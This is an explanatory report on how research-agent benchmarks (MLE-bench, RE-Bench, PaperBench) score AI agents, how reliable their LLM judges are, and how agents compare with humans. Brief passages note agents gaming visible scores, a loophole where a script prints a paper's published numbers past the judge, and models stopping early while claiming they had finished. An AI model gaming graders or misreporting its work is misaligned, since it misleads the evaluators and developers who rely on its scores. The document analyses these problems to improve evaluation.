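
MLE-bench counts medals of any colour as a common unit because scores from different competitions, such as the error in predicting taxi fares and the accuracy in identifying cacti, can't sensibly be averaged. Chan and colleagues also wanted a demanding measure. When they checked in October 2024, only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, and doing so had taken them years.

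But the medal rate counts gold and bronze medals equally, and it gives a submission that narrowly misses a medal no more credit than an empty file. In the experiments of *MLE-World* (2026), no submission won a medal in nine of the 17 contests, so an agent could have improved greatly in those nine without raising its medal rate.

The *above-median share*, the percentage of attempts that beat the median human team, shows some differences that the medal rate misses. In *Diversity over Scale* (2026), three small language models each attempted the 22 low-complexity contests and won three medals, a medal rate of 13.6%. Qwen 3.5 9B beat the median team in five contests, Ministral 8B in four and Granite 4.2 8B in three. So Qwen beat the median team twice without winning a medal, while Granite either won a medal or finished in the bottom half. A difference of one or two contests could easily be luck.

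Some researchers prefer the leaderboard percentile, the share of human entries that a submission beats. It rises with every place gained, but on a crowded leaderboard a small improvement can gain many places. *MLE-World* cites a contest on converting written English into its spoken form, where an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. Percentile and medal rate can also move in opposite directions. When Brilliantov and colleagues ran three copies of their agent side by side, its average percentile rose from 66.5 to 67.8 and its medal rate fell from 55.7% to 52.4%, though both changes were well within the margin of error.

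Raw scores can be used to compare two agents directly, for example on how well they predict taxi fares, without using the leaderboard of human teams. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether the old and new test sets are equally hard. However, raw scores can only be compared within a single contest.

### The first results, October 2024

Chan and colleagues tested four models with AIDE, a scaffold made for Kaggle contests. AIDE writes a solution, runs it and keeps trying to improve it until time runs out. It did better than two general-purpose scaffolds when all three used GPT-4o.

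| Model | No valid submission | Above median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 17.2% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 45.1% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48.9% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 72.7% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

Many runs failed because the agent didn't submit a valid file. GPT-4o submitted nothing in 29% of its runs and an invalid file in another 16%. o1-preview almost always submitted a file, but about one in six was invalid. The validation server would have caught the invalid files, but agents did not always use it, even though the instructions encouraged them to. Agents also ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which ended some runs early, and they rarely considered how long their code would take.

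These failures explain much of o1-preview's lead. It won medals almost twice as often as GPT-4o overall, but among valid submissions their medal rates were about 20% and 16%, respectively. The rates for valid submissions may overstate GPT-4o's relative performance, because its valid submissions probably came more often from the easier contests.

More than half of o1-preview's medals were gold, an average of seven per run through the benchmark. Kaggle requires five golds for Grandmaster, its highest rank, but Chan and colleagues warn against a direct comparison. The agents often had newer technology than the original contestants, and the test sets and grading code differed. Contests like the cactus one, where any score that earns a medal earns gold, may also have raised the number of golds.

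o1-preview won medals in 34.3% of its attempts at low-complexity contests, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. Agents have improved greatly since. *MARS* (2026) reports that an agent using Gemini 3 Pro made a valid submission in every attempt at the medium contests and won a medal in 60.5% of them.

### MLE-bench Lite

Running an agent once on each of the 75 contests takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and Chan and colleagues recommend at least three runs. One run with o1-preview also used 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens. For researchers who can't afford this, Chan and colleagues suggest MLE-bench Lite, which consists of the 22 low-complexity contests. It cuts the maximum to 528 hours per run and the data from 3.3 terabytes to 158 gigabytes.

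Many researchers report only Lite scores. *AutoMLGen* (2025), which covers the full benchmark, had to compare its agent with several others that had results only for Lite. Lite scores are usually much higher than full scores and can change independently of them. With o1-preview as the model, *AutoMLGen* lists a medal rate of 48.2% on the low-complexity contests for a later scaffold called R&D-Agent, 14 points more than Chan and colleagues had measured with AIDE. On the medium contests, which make up half of the benchmark, it lists 8.9%, about the same as AIDE's rate, so the Lite scores alone would overstate the improvement.

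Lite also covers a narrower range of work. It includes contests on tables, text, sound and image classification, but none on locating objects in images or outlining regions in them. Because it has only 22 contests, one extra medal in a single pass raises the score by 4.5 percentage points.

Even two Lite scores may not be comparable, because researchers often change the conditions. The agents in *Diversity over Scale* had no GPU. In *DataMaster* (2026), the agent starts with a working solution and may change only the data, not the model or the training code. *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* counts the best medal won in each contest across a series of experiments, which is closer to a best-of-k result than to the medal rate of a single attempt. Brilliantov and colleagues used 30 contests, a set between Lite and the full benchmark in size, and harder and more varied than Lite. They gave every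 agent the same hardware and 24 hours.

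## RE-Bench: improving a research-engineering result under a time limit

In RE-Bench, METR provides a solution that runs but is slow or inaccurate, and the task is to improve it as much as possible before time runs out. An MLE-bench agent, by contrast, starts with data and has to write its own solution. METR built RE-Bench's seven problems by hand and calls them environments. People and agents get the same machine and starting solution.

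In most RE-Bench environments, agents can run the scoring program themselves. They can change something, check the score and keep the change if it helped. MLE-bench agents, which see no score, sometimes replace a good solution with a worse one. A visible score makes that mistake easier to avoid, but agents can also try to game it.

### The seven environments

| Environment | The job | What the agent tries to improve |
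|---|---|---|
| Optimize LLM Foundry | Speed up a script that trains a language model | Running time |
| Optimize a Kernel | Speed up a small program that runs on a graphics processor | Running time |
| Embedding repair | Restore a damaged language model | Loss |
| Restricted MLM | Build a model that fills in hidden words, using only a few permitted operations | Loss |
| Scaling Law Experiment | Use small training runs to predict the best set-up for a large one | Quality of the prediction |
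| Finetune GPT-2 for QA | Train a small, old model to answer questions | Quality of the answers |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | Write a scaffold that helps a language model solve contest problems in the programming language Rust | Share of problems solved |

The *loss* is a measure of how wrong a model's predictions are, so lower is better.

In the repair task, the agent gets a model with a deliberately corrupted embedding, the part that turns each token into a list of numbers. It also gets a smaller, undamaged model for reference. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes how Amazon's model first assumed that the damaged network had 12 layers and 768 numbers per token, then worked out from error messages that the correct figures were 13 and 1,600. It rebuilt the network accordingly, but the file it submitted crashed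 the scoring program and got no score.

*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later Amazon model made the simpler mistake of trying to copy the small model's embedding into the large one, which failed because the two had different dimensions. The task mainly requires careful diagnosis, since only one part of the model is broken and the agent should leave the rest alone.

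Restricted MLM requires more invention. The permitted operations include basic arithmetic, matrix multiplication and a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The agent has to find substitutes for other functions that ordinary language models use, such as softmax, which turns numbers into probabilities. Nova Premier produced a model that obeyed the rules but had a loss of about 7.84, roughly the same as the starting model. If this is the usual loss for language models, the model typically gave the correct word a probability of about 1 in 2,500. Nova 2.0 Lite tried several designs but overlooked the need to train the model.

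### Making a training script faster

The script in Optimize LLM Foundry fine-tunes a language model (trains an existing model further) on four Nvidia H100 graphics processors. The starting version takes 300 seconds and the reference solution takes 94, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). The agent can edit the program that launches the training and a settings file.

The new script must produce nearly the same model as the old one. The scoring program compares the two models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, and adds up the absolute differences:

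difference = Σᵢ |wᵢ − wᵢ′|

Here wᵢ is a weight in the model from the original script and wᵢ′ is the same weight in the agent's version. If the total is too large, the submission gets no valid score. Without this limit, an agent could make the script faster by training less.

The agent therefore has to find out which steps are slow and judge which savings are safe. Removing an unnecessary data-preparation step saves time without changing the final weights. Raising the batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update of its weights, is riskier. Doubling it while keeping the amount of data the same halves the number of updates, so the model ends up with different weights.

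Both Amazon models tried a batch size of 32, and Nova Premier's edit shows that the original was 16. Nova 2.0 Lite's first attempts to raise the batch size failed the check on the weights. It eventually found a valid solution by trial and error, but Krishna and colleagues comment that it would have searched more efficiently if it had better understood how training works. The visible score helped because the agent could discover and undo a bad change without first understanding why it was bad.

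### Predicting a scaling law

A *scaling law* is a formula that relates a model's loss to its size, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Researchers use these formulas to plan large training runs from the results of small ones. In the Scaling Law Experiment, the agent can run only small experiments and has to predict which set-up would work best with much more computing power.

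The best design for a small model may not be the best for a large one. In this made-up example, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts design A's loss by 10% and design B's by 15%.

| Computing budget | Loss of design A | Loss of design B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.40 |
| 10 | 3.60 | 3.74 |
| 100 | 3.24 | 3.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.92 | 2.70 |

Suppose the agent can run experiments only at budgets of 1 and 10. Design A has the lower loss at both, but an agent that extends the two trends to 1,000 will correctly choose B. This prediction is sensitive to small measurement errors. If the agent had measured B's loss at budget 10 as 3.86 instead of 3.74, the same calculation would have given B a loss of 2.97 at 1,000, and the agent would have chosen A.

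An agent therefore has to decide which experiments would be most informative, and whether to use its budget to test new set-ups or to repeat measurements it doesn't trust. It must also consider whether the trend will continue beyond the range it has tested. Trial and error is much less useful than in the speed task because this environment hides the score, as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains. The agent can check its small experiments, but not its final prediction. This task is closer than the speed task to what people usually mean by research.

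### The normalised score

Unlike MLE-bench, RE-Bench has no leaderboard of human teams to compare a result with, so evaluators need a reference solution, as Testini and colleagues point out. The normalised score is the agent's improvement on the starting solution divided by the reference solution's improvement on it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the starting model has a loss of 5.0 and the reference model a loss of 3.0. An agent that gets the loss down to 3.5 scores

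(3.5 − 5.0) / (3.0 − 5.0) = −1.5 / −2.0 = 0.75

The formula works whether high or low results are better, because the signs cancel. If the starting solution has a loss of 5.0 and the reference solution has a loss of 3.0, they score 0 and 1, and a loss of 2.6 scores 1.2. A score above 1 means that the agent has beaten the reference solution, but a better solution may still be possible, and some human engineers may do better than the agent.

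*OWE-Bench* uses the same formula but replaces the reference solution with a "ceiling", an estimate of what current technology can achieve, and caps scores at 1. Some ceilings are exact, such as solving every chess puzzle in a set, while others are engineering estimates or a small margin beyond the best known design. RE-Bench's reference point is easier to establish, since someone only has to write a good solution, but its meaning is less definite.

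The score also depends on how the evaluator expresses the result. Gemini 3.1 Pro cut the running time of the LLM Foundry script from 300 seconds to 47. If the result is the time in seconds, the normalised score is

(47 − 300) / (94 − 300) = 1.23

If the score is calculated from the logarithm of the time, so that each halving counts equally, it is 1.60. Google DeepMind describes the result as double the human-normalised baseline, which matches the ratio of the two times, 94/47, but neither figure. All three numbers describe the same script, so a published score is hard to interpret unless the developer also gives the raw result.

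### What the average hides

A graded score distinguishes results that a pass mark at the reference solution would treat as the same. Agents that scored 0.1 and 0.9 would both fail, so a safety team would miss the progress between them, and scripts that took 94 and 47 seconds would both pass. Graded scoring also suits research engineering because a faster program or a lower loss is usually still useful.

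However, a pass or fail is easier to interpret than a normalised score, especially when the pass mark is an average human result, as it was for Kwa and colleagues. A normalised score of 0.6 stands for a different achievement in each environment.

Averaging scores across the environments makes this worse. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one agent scores 0.9 in all seven environments, and another scores 0.4 in six and 3.9 in the seventh. Both average 0.9, but the first nearly matches the reference solution in every environment, while the second is weak in six and outstanding in one. A safety team would probably want to know which agent it had, because even an agent that can't repair a model may save a laboratory a lot of money by making its training scripts faster.

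Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro scored roughly twice as high as the Gemini 2.5 models on Optimize LLM Foundry and the Scaling Law Experiment, but about the same on the other tasks. The average score alone would have made this look like a moderate improvement on every task.

The average also gives more weight to tasks whose reference solution is easy to beat. If the reference script for LLM Foundry had taken 200 seconds instead of 94, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 47 seconds would have scored 2.53 instead of 1.23 on the scale in seconds. That would raise the average of seven tasks by almost 0.2 for the same work.

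### How developers have adapted the benchmark

Google DeepMind uses RE-Bench to check whether its models are approaching capability levels that would call for stronger safeguards. One such level is the ability to fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at a comparable cost. Google DeepMind reasons that RE-Bench covers only a small part of AI researchers' work, so a model that does poorly on it is unlikely to speed up AI progress much. High scores on RE-Bench, like those on SWE-bench, are weaker evidence about a model's abilities than low scores.

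Google DeepMind left out two RE-Bench tasks, Finetune GPT-2 for QA and Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest, because they need internet access. For the other five, it used a slightly modified version of METR's Modular scaffold. It gave each task 32 hours, divided into 16 attempts of up to two hours each, and took the best result.

To estimate how much that best result depends on luck, Google DeepMind made 24 attempts at each task. It repeatedly drew samples of 16 from the 24, recorded the highest score in each sample and calculated a confidence interval from the spread of these scores. This method, called bootstrapping, normally allows the same attempt to appear more than once in a sample. In that case, only about half of the samples contain the best of the 24 attempts, so one exceptional run can strongly affect the estimate.

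Taking the best of 16 attempts is reasonable when the agent can see its scores, because it could pick out the best attempt itself. In the Scaling Law Experiment the agent can't see its scores, so Google DeepMind used the average of all the scores for that task. An average over the five tasks therefore combines four best-of-16 scores with one average score. A developer that gave the agent one long attempt per task could get a quite different score from the same model.

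By this method, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.04. Google DeepMind later reported 1.27 for Gemini 3.1 Pro in Deep Think mode, which makes the model reason more before it answers. Some of the improvement may come from that extra reasoning rather than from a better model. Both averages exceed the reference solutions' score of 1, but Google DeepMind judged both models to be below the threshold at which it would issue a warning. It evidently doesn't regard matching the reference solutions as a sign that a model can replace a research team.

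Amazon's two reports describe agents' work on three RE-Bench tasks, chosen because they gave clear signals about the model's abilities, but give no normalised scores to compare with Google DeepMind's 1.04. For Nova Premier, METR read the full transcripts of six tasks and re-scored the submissions by hand after removing faults caused by the scaffold. Krishna and colleagues report that METR found every solution either broken or substantially worse than the reference.

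For Nova 2.0 Lite, METR relied mainly on RE-Bench transcripts and scores from standard benchmarks. Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out that poor testing had hidden much of the model's ability. METR concluded in both cases that the model had not reached Amazon's threshold for automating AI research. Readers can check that conclusion only against short excerpts from the transcripts.

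Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists a similar internal suite for AI research, with tasks on kernels, time series forecasting, training language models and teaching a four-legged robot by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The kernels task sounds much like one in RE-Bench, but scores from the two suites can be compared only if both use the same starting code, reference solution and time budget.

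## PaperBench: replicating published research, graded by rubric

PaperBench divides each paper into small requirements, and a language model checks them one by one. It does this because a machine-learning paper usually reports many results from several experiments, and no single number shows whether someone has reproduced them. In an RE-Bench task, by contrast, the agent has one number to improve.

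### The task

The agent has to reproduce a paper's experimental results from scratch, without looking at the authors' code. It gets the paper and a list of clarifications from the authors, including what it can leave out.

Starace and colleagues picked the 20 papers from those that ICML 2024 had chosen for talks or special mention. They left out purely theoretical papers and any that required several machines, new data from human participants or a closed model such as GPT-4. These limits allow each replication to run on a single computer, but they also exclude the large training runs that leading AI companies depend on. Starace and colleagues asked 42 authors for help, and 20 agreed.

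An attempt has three stages:

1. The agent reads the paper, writes code and can run experiments. It hands in a repository with a script called `reproduce.sh`, which has to run everything and generate the results.
2. The evaluators copy the repository to a fresh machine with one A10 graphics processor and run `reproduce.sh` there.
3. A language model, the judge, compares the code, the log and the output files with the rubric.

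The fresh run guards against results typed in by hand, because the judge accepts only result files that the script just created or changed. It also exposes code that works only on the agent's own machine, for example because the script doesn't install a package that the agent had installed there. But a script that prints the paper's published numbers would still produce new files. The judge doesn't see the rest of the source code when it checks results, so it might miss this trick if the numbers were in another file. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes.

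PaperBench allowed the agents' scripts to run for up to 12 hours, but they finished after 5.5 minutes on average, so most of them could hardly have repeated a paper's full experiments.

### The rubric

A rubric is a tree of requirements. The root requirement is that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. Each contribution gets a branch, which splits into narrower requirements until an expert who knows the paper could check each one in less than 15 minutes. The judge marks each of these final requirements, called *leaves*, as passed or failed.

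For each paper, two research engineers drafted the rubric, colleagues reviewed it, and one of the paper's authors corrected and approved it. This took several weeks per paper. The agent doesn't see the rubric, so it has to work out which results matter.

The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 leaves of three types. The examples come from the rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*, a paper about predicting which inputs a language model will start to get wrong after someone corrects its other mistakes.

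| Type of leaf | What the judge checks | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code development | The source code appears to implement something correctly | Code runs a language model called BART0 on a test set and marks its answers by exact match | 3,674 |
| Execution | `reproduce.sh` actually ran it | The script has tested one version of the forecasting method in every set-up in the paper and recorded the scores | 4,076 |
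| Result match | The output agrees with the paper | The recorded scores show that removing one component makes the forecasts worse in every set-up | 566 |

Replication means matching a paper's results, but if the rubric had only result-match leaves, an agent that wrote nine-tenths of the code correctly would score zero. Code-development leaves are not enough on their own either, because in practice nobody can reliably tell whether code works by reading it.

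The number of leaves per paper ranges from 69 to 1,963, but every paper counts equally in the benchmark's average, so a single leaf affects that average much more in a short rubric than in a long one.

### Working out a replication score

Every leaf and branch has a weight, which expresses its importance relative to its neighbours, not its difficulty. A passed leaf scores 1 and a failed leaf 0. The score of a branch is the weighted average of the parts below it:

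score = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

where sᵢ is the score of a part and wᵢ is its weight. The score at the root is the replication score.

Take an invented rubric with two branches, "method" with a weight of 3 and "results" with a weight of 1. The method branch has three leaves:

| Leaf | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | Pass |
| Training | 1 | Fail |
| Evaluation | 1 | Pass |

The method branch scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0 + 1 × 1) / 4 = 0.75. The results branch fails and scores 0. The replication score is

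(3 × 0.75 + 1 × 0) / 4 = 0.5625, or 56.25%

The agent gets more than half of the credit without reproducing any results. The model leaf alone is worth 3/4 × 2/4, or 37.5% of the total.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026), a later benchmark from UniPat AI with 93 papers from fields such as photonics, chemistry and robotics, shows that agents can earn partial credit on many papers while coming close to replicating only a few. The highest average score was 59.08%, but no agent scored above 90% on more than 13 papers. PaperBench's main metric is the average score alone, which doesn't show how many papers an agent came close to replicating.

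### The first results, April 2025

Starace and colleagues used their simple scaffold to run each model three times on every paper. The table gives the overall replication score and the score for each type of leaf.

| Model | Overall | Code development | Execution | Result match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 35.4% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 19.5% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | 9.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
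| GPT-4o | 4.1% | 7.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 5.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

Claude wrote about a third of the required code and reproduced almost none of the results, so its score of 21.0% does not mean that it replicated a fifth of the research. Code-development leaves must have carried more than half of the weight for its overall score to be that high. An agent that wrote flawless code but never ran it would therefore probably score above 50%.

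All the models except Claude often stopped early, claiming they had finished or had met a problem they couldn't solve. A scaffold that kept o1 working raised its score to 24.4%. On three of the papers, researchers given 48 hours scored higher than o1.

These models are now old. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its best model on the benchmark until then. It soon reported that GPT-5.2-Codex had scored higher than both. But OpenAI used only the ten papers that need less than 10 gigabytes of outside data and did not let the agents browse the web, so its scores can't be compared with the 21.0%.

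### The judge and JudgeEval

For each leaf, the judge receives the paper, the authors' clarifications, the requirement and the relevant files from the submission. If the submission is too long, the judge ranks the files by relevance and reads at most ten. It then writes what a correct solution should look like, compares the submission with that description and scores the requirement 0 or 1.

In the main experiment, the judge was OpenAI's o3-mini. Hiring an expert to grade a submission instead would cost an estimated $1,200, for 12 hours at $100 an hour.

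Starace and colleagues built JudgeEval to test how far they could trust automated judges. It uses partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and some adapted from the papers' original code. People graded every leaf of the rubrics by hand, and the automated judges then graded the same leaves.

The main measure is the F1 score, which combines *precision* and *recall*. Precision is the share of leaves passed by the judge that people had also passed, and recall is the share of leaves passed by people that the judge also passed.

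F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge that always agrees with the human grades scores 1. Random guessing scored 0.49.

| Judge | F1, all leaves | Code development | Execution | Result match | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |

Starace and colleagues chose o3-mini because it nearly matched o1 at less than a tenth of the cost. They consider it a reasonable stand-in for a human grader, though less accurate than an expert. The overall figure somewhat overstates its accuracy, because o3-mini is weakest on code-development leaves, where the agents had earned nearly all their points. Five papers are also a small sample, and code adapted from the original authors may be easier or harder to grade than an agent's.

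### What the judge's errors do to a score

o3-mini's accuracy on JudgeEval was also 0.83, so it disagreed with the human grade on about one leaf in six. Whether this matters depends on how much of the error is random and how much is systematic.

Random error largely averages out. A PaperBench rubric has about 400 leaves on average. Suppose that they all have the same weight and that the judge gets each one wrong with a probability of 17%, independently of the others. If it graded the same submission many times, the scores would have a standard deviation of

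√(0.17 × 0.83 / 400) ≈ 0.019

or 1.9 percentage points. Over 20 papers, this shrinks to about 0.4 points. Unequal weights would make both figures larger, and so would mistakes that come in clusters. If the judge overlooks an important file, for instance, it may wrongly fail dozens of leaves at once.

Systematic error remains however many leaves there are. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the formula for the score to expect from an imperfect judge:

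expected score = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Here θ is the share of leaves that should pass, q₁ is the probability that the judge passes a leaf that should pass, and q₀ is the probability that the judge fails a leaf that should fail.

Suppose that q₁ and q₀ are both 0.83 and that a submission should pass 80 of 400 leaves, a true score of 20%. The judge will correctly pass about 66 of those 80 and wrongly pass about 54 of the other 320, for a total of about 120 leaves, or 30%. For a submission with a true score of 80%, the same judge would report about 70%. It therefore raises the scores of weak agents and lowers those of strong ones, even though it is equally accurate on leaves that should pass and leaves that should fail.

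PaperBench's judge can't have wrongly passed 17% of failing leaves for the weakest agents, because even a worthless submission would then have scored 17%, and four of the six models scored 6% or less. The judge probably rejects nearly empty repositories easily and makes more mistakes with code that looks plausible. If so, its error rate differs from one agent to another.

That makes the bias hard to remove. The formula can be turned round to recover the true score:

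θ = (judged score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This works only if people have graded enough similar submissions to estimate q₀ and q₁. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of error rates for several models without justification, and adds that a small remaining bias can reverse the order of two models that are nearly tied. Claude's lead of almost eight points over o1 is probably too large for such a bias to reverse. Starace and colleagues' standard error of 0.8 points for Claude's score does not account for bias in the judge.

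### Later tests of rubric judges

Newer judges are very consistent when they grade the same work repeatedly. For *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Claude Opus 4.5 graded 30 answers five times and gave the same verdict every time on 99.2% of 510 rubric items. In *MLIRBench* (2026), which tests reasoning about compilers, the average score of each of nine models changed by at most 1.15 points out of 100 when GPT-5.4 Mini repeated the grading.

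Replacing the judge has a larger effect. When GPT-4.1 graded the same MLIRBench answers, the averages rose by 1.21 to 6.67 points, although the top three models stayed in the same order. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) found that a judge from a different model family ranked the agents identically but scored them about 11.5 points higher, which is more than the gap between Claude and o1 on PaperBench. Starace and colleagues hope that better judges will make PaperBench scores more reliable over time, but scores from each new judge wouldn't be comparable with older ones unless someone regraded the old submissions.

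A judge may also favour its own work. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked nine agents to write follow-up papers on 15 open scientific problems, with GPT-6 Astra as the judge. None of the 135 papers met every condition the scientists had set. GPT-6 Astra's own papers passed the check for honest reporting most often, 11 times out of 15. They may well have been the most honest, but averaging the judge's four gradings can remove only random error, not a preference for its own style. PaperBench shows no obvious sign of this problem, since its judge, o3-mini, also had the lowest score as an agent.

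Comparisons with human graders support PaperBench's use of pass-or-fail leaves. In *ResearchRubrics* (2025), LLM judges reached an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 against human grades on pass-or-fail items, and about 20 points less when they could also give partial credit. Starace and colleagues tried having their judge score whole branches of the rubric from 0 to 1. This cut the cost of grading one submission to a tenth and barely changed its score, but it worked badly in some cases.

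It is less clear how often the human grades are right. For *FinResearchBench II* (2026), experts graded 4,052 rubric items about financial reports. Two experts agreed 81.1% of the time on average, while a language model and an expert agreed 84.8% of the time. If PaperBench's leaves are as debatable, some of o3-mini's 17% may be ordinary differences of opinion. However, *BLUEX v2* (2026) found that two people grading answers to Brazilian university entrance exams agreed on 94.5% of items, while its judge agreed with one of them on only 87.0% and with the other on 89.5%. Most of that judge's mistakes were passing answers that should have failed. Code is different enough from exam answers that PaperBench's judge may instead tend to fail work that should pass.

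Agreement between judges also doesn't show that they grade as people would. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubric wording made language models agree more with one another, but not with people.

Some replication benchmarks rely less on a judge. *ReplicationBench* (2025), on astrophysics, compares the agent's numbers with the published ones and accepts them if they fall within a margin set by the paper's authors. This removes the judge's opinion from the score, but an agent whose code is almost right gets nothing for that task. *PAPERBENCHX* uses programs to check units and numerical accuracy, and a language model only where a requirement needs scientific interpretation.

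### PaperBench Code-Dev

Starace and colleagues estimate that a full evaluation of o1 on all 20 papers costs about $8,000, plus $66 per paper for grading. To reduce the cost, they released PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the agent only has to write the code. This variant skips running `reproduce.sh`, and the judge grades only the code-development leaves. The agent doesn't need a GPU, grading costs about $10 per paper, and the runs can probably be half as long.

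With the same scaffold, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev and 24.4% on the full benchmark. It scored 43.3% on the code leaves of the full benchmark, so Code-Dev seems to measure coding accurately. However, Code-Dev leaves out execution and results, where o1 scored only 4.5% and 0.0%.

Starace and colleagues call the correlation between o1's Code-Dev and full scores weak, at r = 0.48. Code-Dev scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in full scores (r² = 0.23). Some correlation is expected because the code leaves also make up much of the full score, but agents' scores vary a lot from run to run, which would lower the correlation even if the two scores were closely related. The figure comes from a single model, so it doesn't show how well Code-Dev ranks different models.

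The weak correlation matters because many later papers report only Code-Dev scores. *ReproAgent* (2026) compares systems that turn papers into code, with scores from 45.1% for PaperCoder to 73.5% for DeepCode and 73.7% for ReproAgent itself. These are large improvements in writing code that a judge rates highly, but they don't show that the code runs or produces the paper's results. The scores also depend entirely on the rubric leaves that o3-mini graded least accurately in JudgeEval, and a lead of 0.2 points is too small to be meaningful with any judge.

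*ReproAgent* also compares its 73.7% with Claude's 19.8% under PaperBench's simple scaffold. The 19.8% averages scores over the full benchmark, including the execution and result leaves, on which Claude scored almost nothing. Claude scored 35.4% on code leaves alone, so the improvement is about 38 points, not 54. Part of the improvement must come from the newer model, because ReproAgent used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the older result is from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

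*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) uses only a "lite" selection of the Code-Dev papers and stops the baseline agents after one hour. A "PaperBench score" may therefore cover 20 papers including experiments, OpenAI's set of ten, 20 papers graded on code alone, or a few of those code-only papers.

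## What the comparison with humans shows

A replication score of 21% on PaperBench is hard to interpret without knowing how well researchers would do on the same papers. A human baseline, meaning people's results on the same or comparable tasks, provides that comparison. But researchers use the term "human baseline" for four kinds of evidence, which support very different claims of "human level" performance.

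| Baseline | Where it occurs | What an agent's success permits one to claim |
|---|---|---|
| People who attempted the tasks under roughly the agent's conditions | RE-Bench, PaperBench | The agent did as well as these people on these tasks in this many hours |
| Past contestants who worked under other conditions | MLE-bench | The submission would have reached this rank on an old leaderboard, if the old and new test sets are equally hard |
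| Estimates of how long people would need | SWE-bench Verified | The agent solves tasks that reviewers expected to take an engineer this long |
| People who wrote the original solution | SWE-bench's gold patches, the papers in PaperBench | The agent did something that at least one person has done |

Original solutions are the weakest baseline. SWE-bench's creators discarded gold patches, the original human fixes, that failed the hidden tests, so the remaining ones are guaranteed to score 100%. OpenAI expects a typical engineer to score lower. Starace and colleagues found that the original code for the papers in PaperBench is often incomplete or contains bugs, so even the papers' authors might lose points on the benchmark.

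The programmer who wrote a gold patch also usually knew the project well. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of this familiarity on issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The maintainers fixed them 5 to 18 times faster than outside contractors. One error took a maintainer 5 minutes to fix and a contractor 81. The comparison covers only four issues, but the difference is large enough that an agent could match the contractors and still be far behind the maintainers.

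The time estimates for SWE-bench Verified assume an engineer who has already spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR's timings suggest that these estimates are too low for the shortest repairs but about right for longer ones. Two tasks labelled "1 to 4 hours" each took its contractors between two and three hours. Newcomers probably need some time to learn their way around a project, however small the repair. The labels are useful for sorting tasks by difficulty, but not for showing that an agent is faster than an engineer.

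### PhD researchers on PaperBench

Starace and colleagues recruited eight people who had a PhD in machine learning or were studying for one, at universities such as Berkeley, Cambridge and Cornell, and who had passed a technical test. The participants worked on four of PaperBench's 20 papers, with three independent attempts at each. Participants were assigned to the papers they felt most confident about replicating.

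Participants worked under conditions close to the agents'. They received the same materials, nearly the same instructions and one A10 graphics processor. Because of a shortage, four attempts used an A100 instead, which may have sped them up a little. Participants could use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot, but not the websites on the paper's blacklist.

Participants worked part-time over up to four weeks. After one week, Starace and colleagues evaluated the three attempts at each paper and let only the best continue. Working hours included time when experiments ran unattended, for example overnight. The continued attempt at one paper ended after 24 hours, which left three papers with a result at 48 hours. On those three papers, the participants scored 41.4% and OpenAI's o1 scored 26.6%.

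### Agents started faster and people overtook them

Starace and colleagues ran o1 for 36 hours with the scaffold that kept it from stopping early. They graded its work after 1, 3, 6, 12 and 36 hours and compared it with snapshots of the human attempts. o1 led at first, but its score hardly rose after the first hour. The humans started slowly but were ahead after 24 hours.

PaperBench suggests that o1 could write a lot of code quickly but couldn't work out how to improve it, while people may have spent the first hours digesting the paper they were replicating. It adds that RE-Bench had found the same pattern, with agents ahead at first and people ahead when both had more time.

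Which side scores higher therefore depends on the time limit: o1 would have beaten the PhD researchers in a six-hour test, but they beat it in the two-day test. The 24-hour point at which people overtook the agent also applies only to o1, a model from December 2024. Newer agents complete much longer tasks, so people would probably overtake them later, if at all.

Kwa and colleagues report that METR collected the human results for RE-Bench from skilled professionals, who could use AI tools and were supposed to get the best score they could in eight hours. The professionals' average score was the pass mark for agents. OpenAI's o3 reached it in 40% of its attempts, o4-mini in 27% and o1 in 7%.

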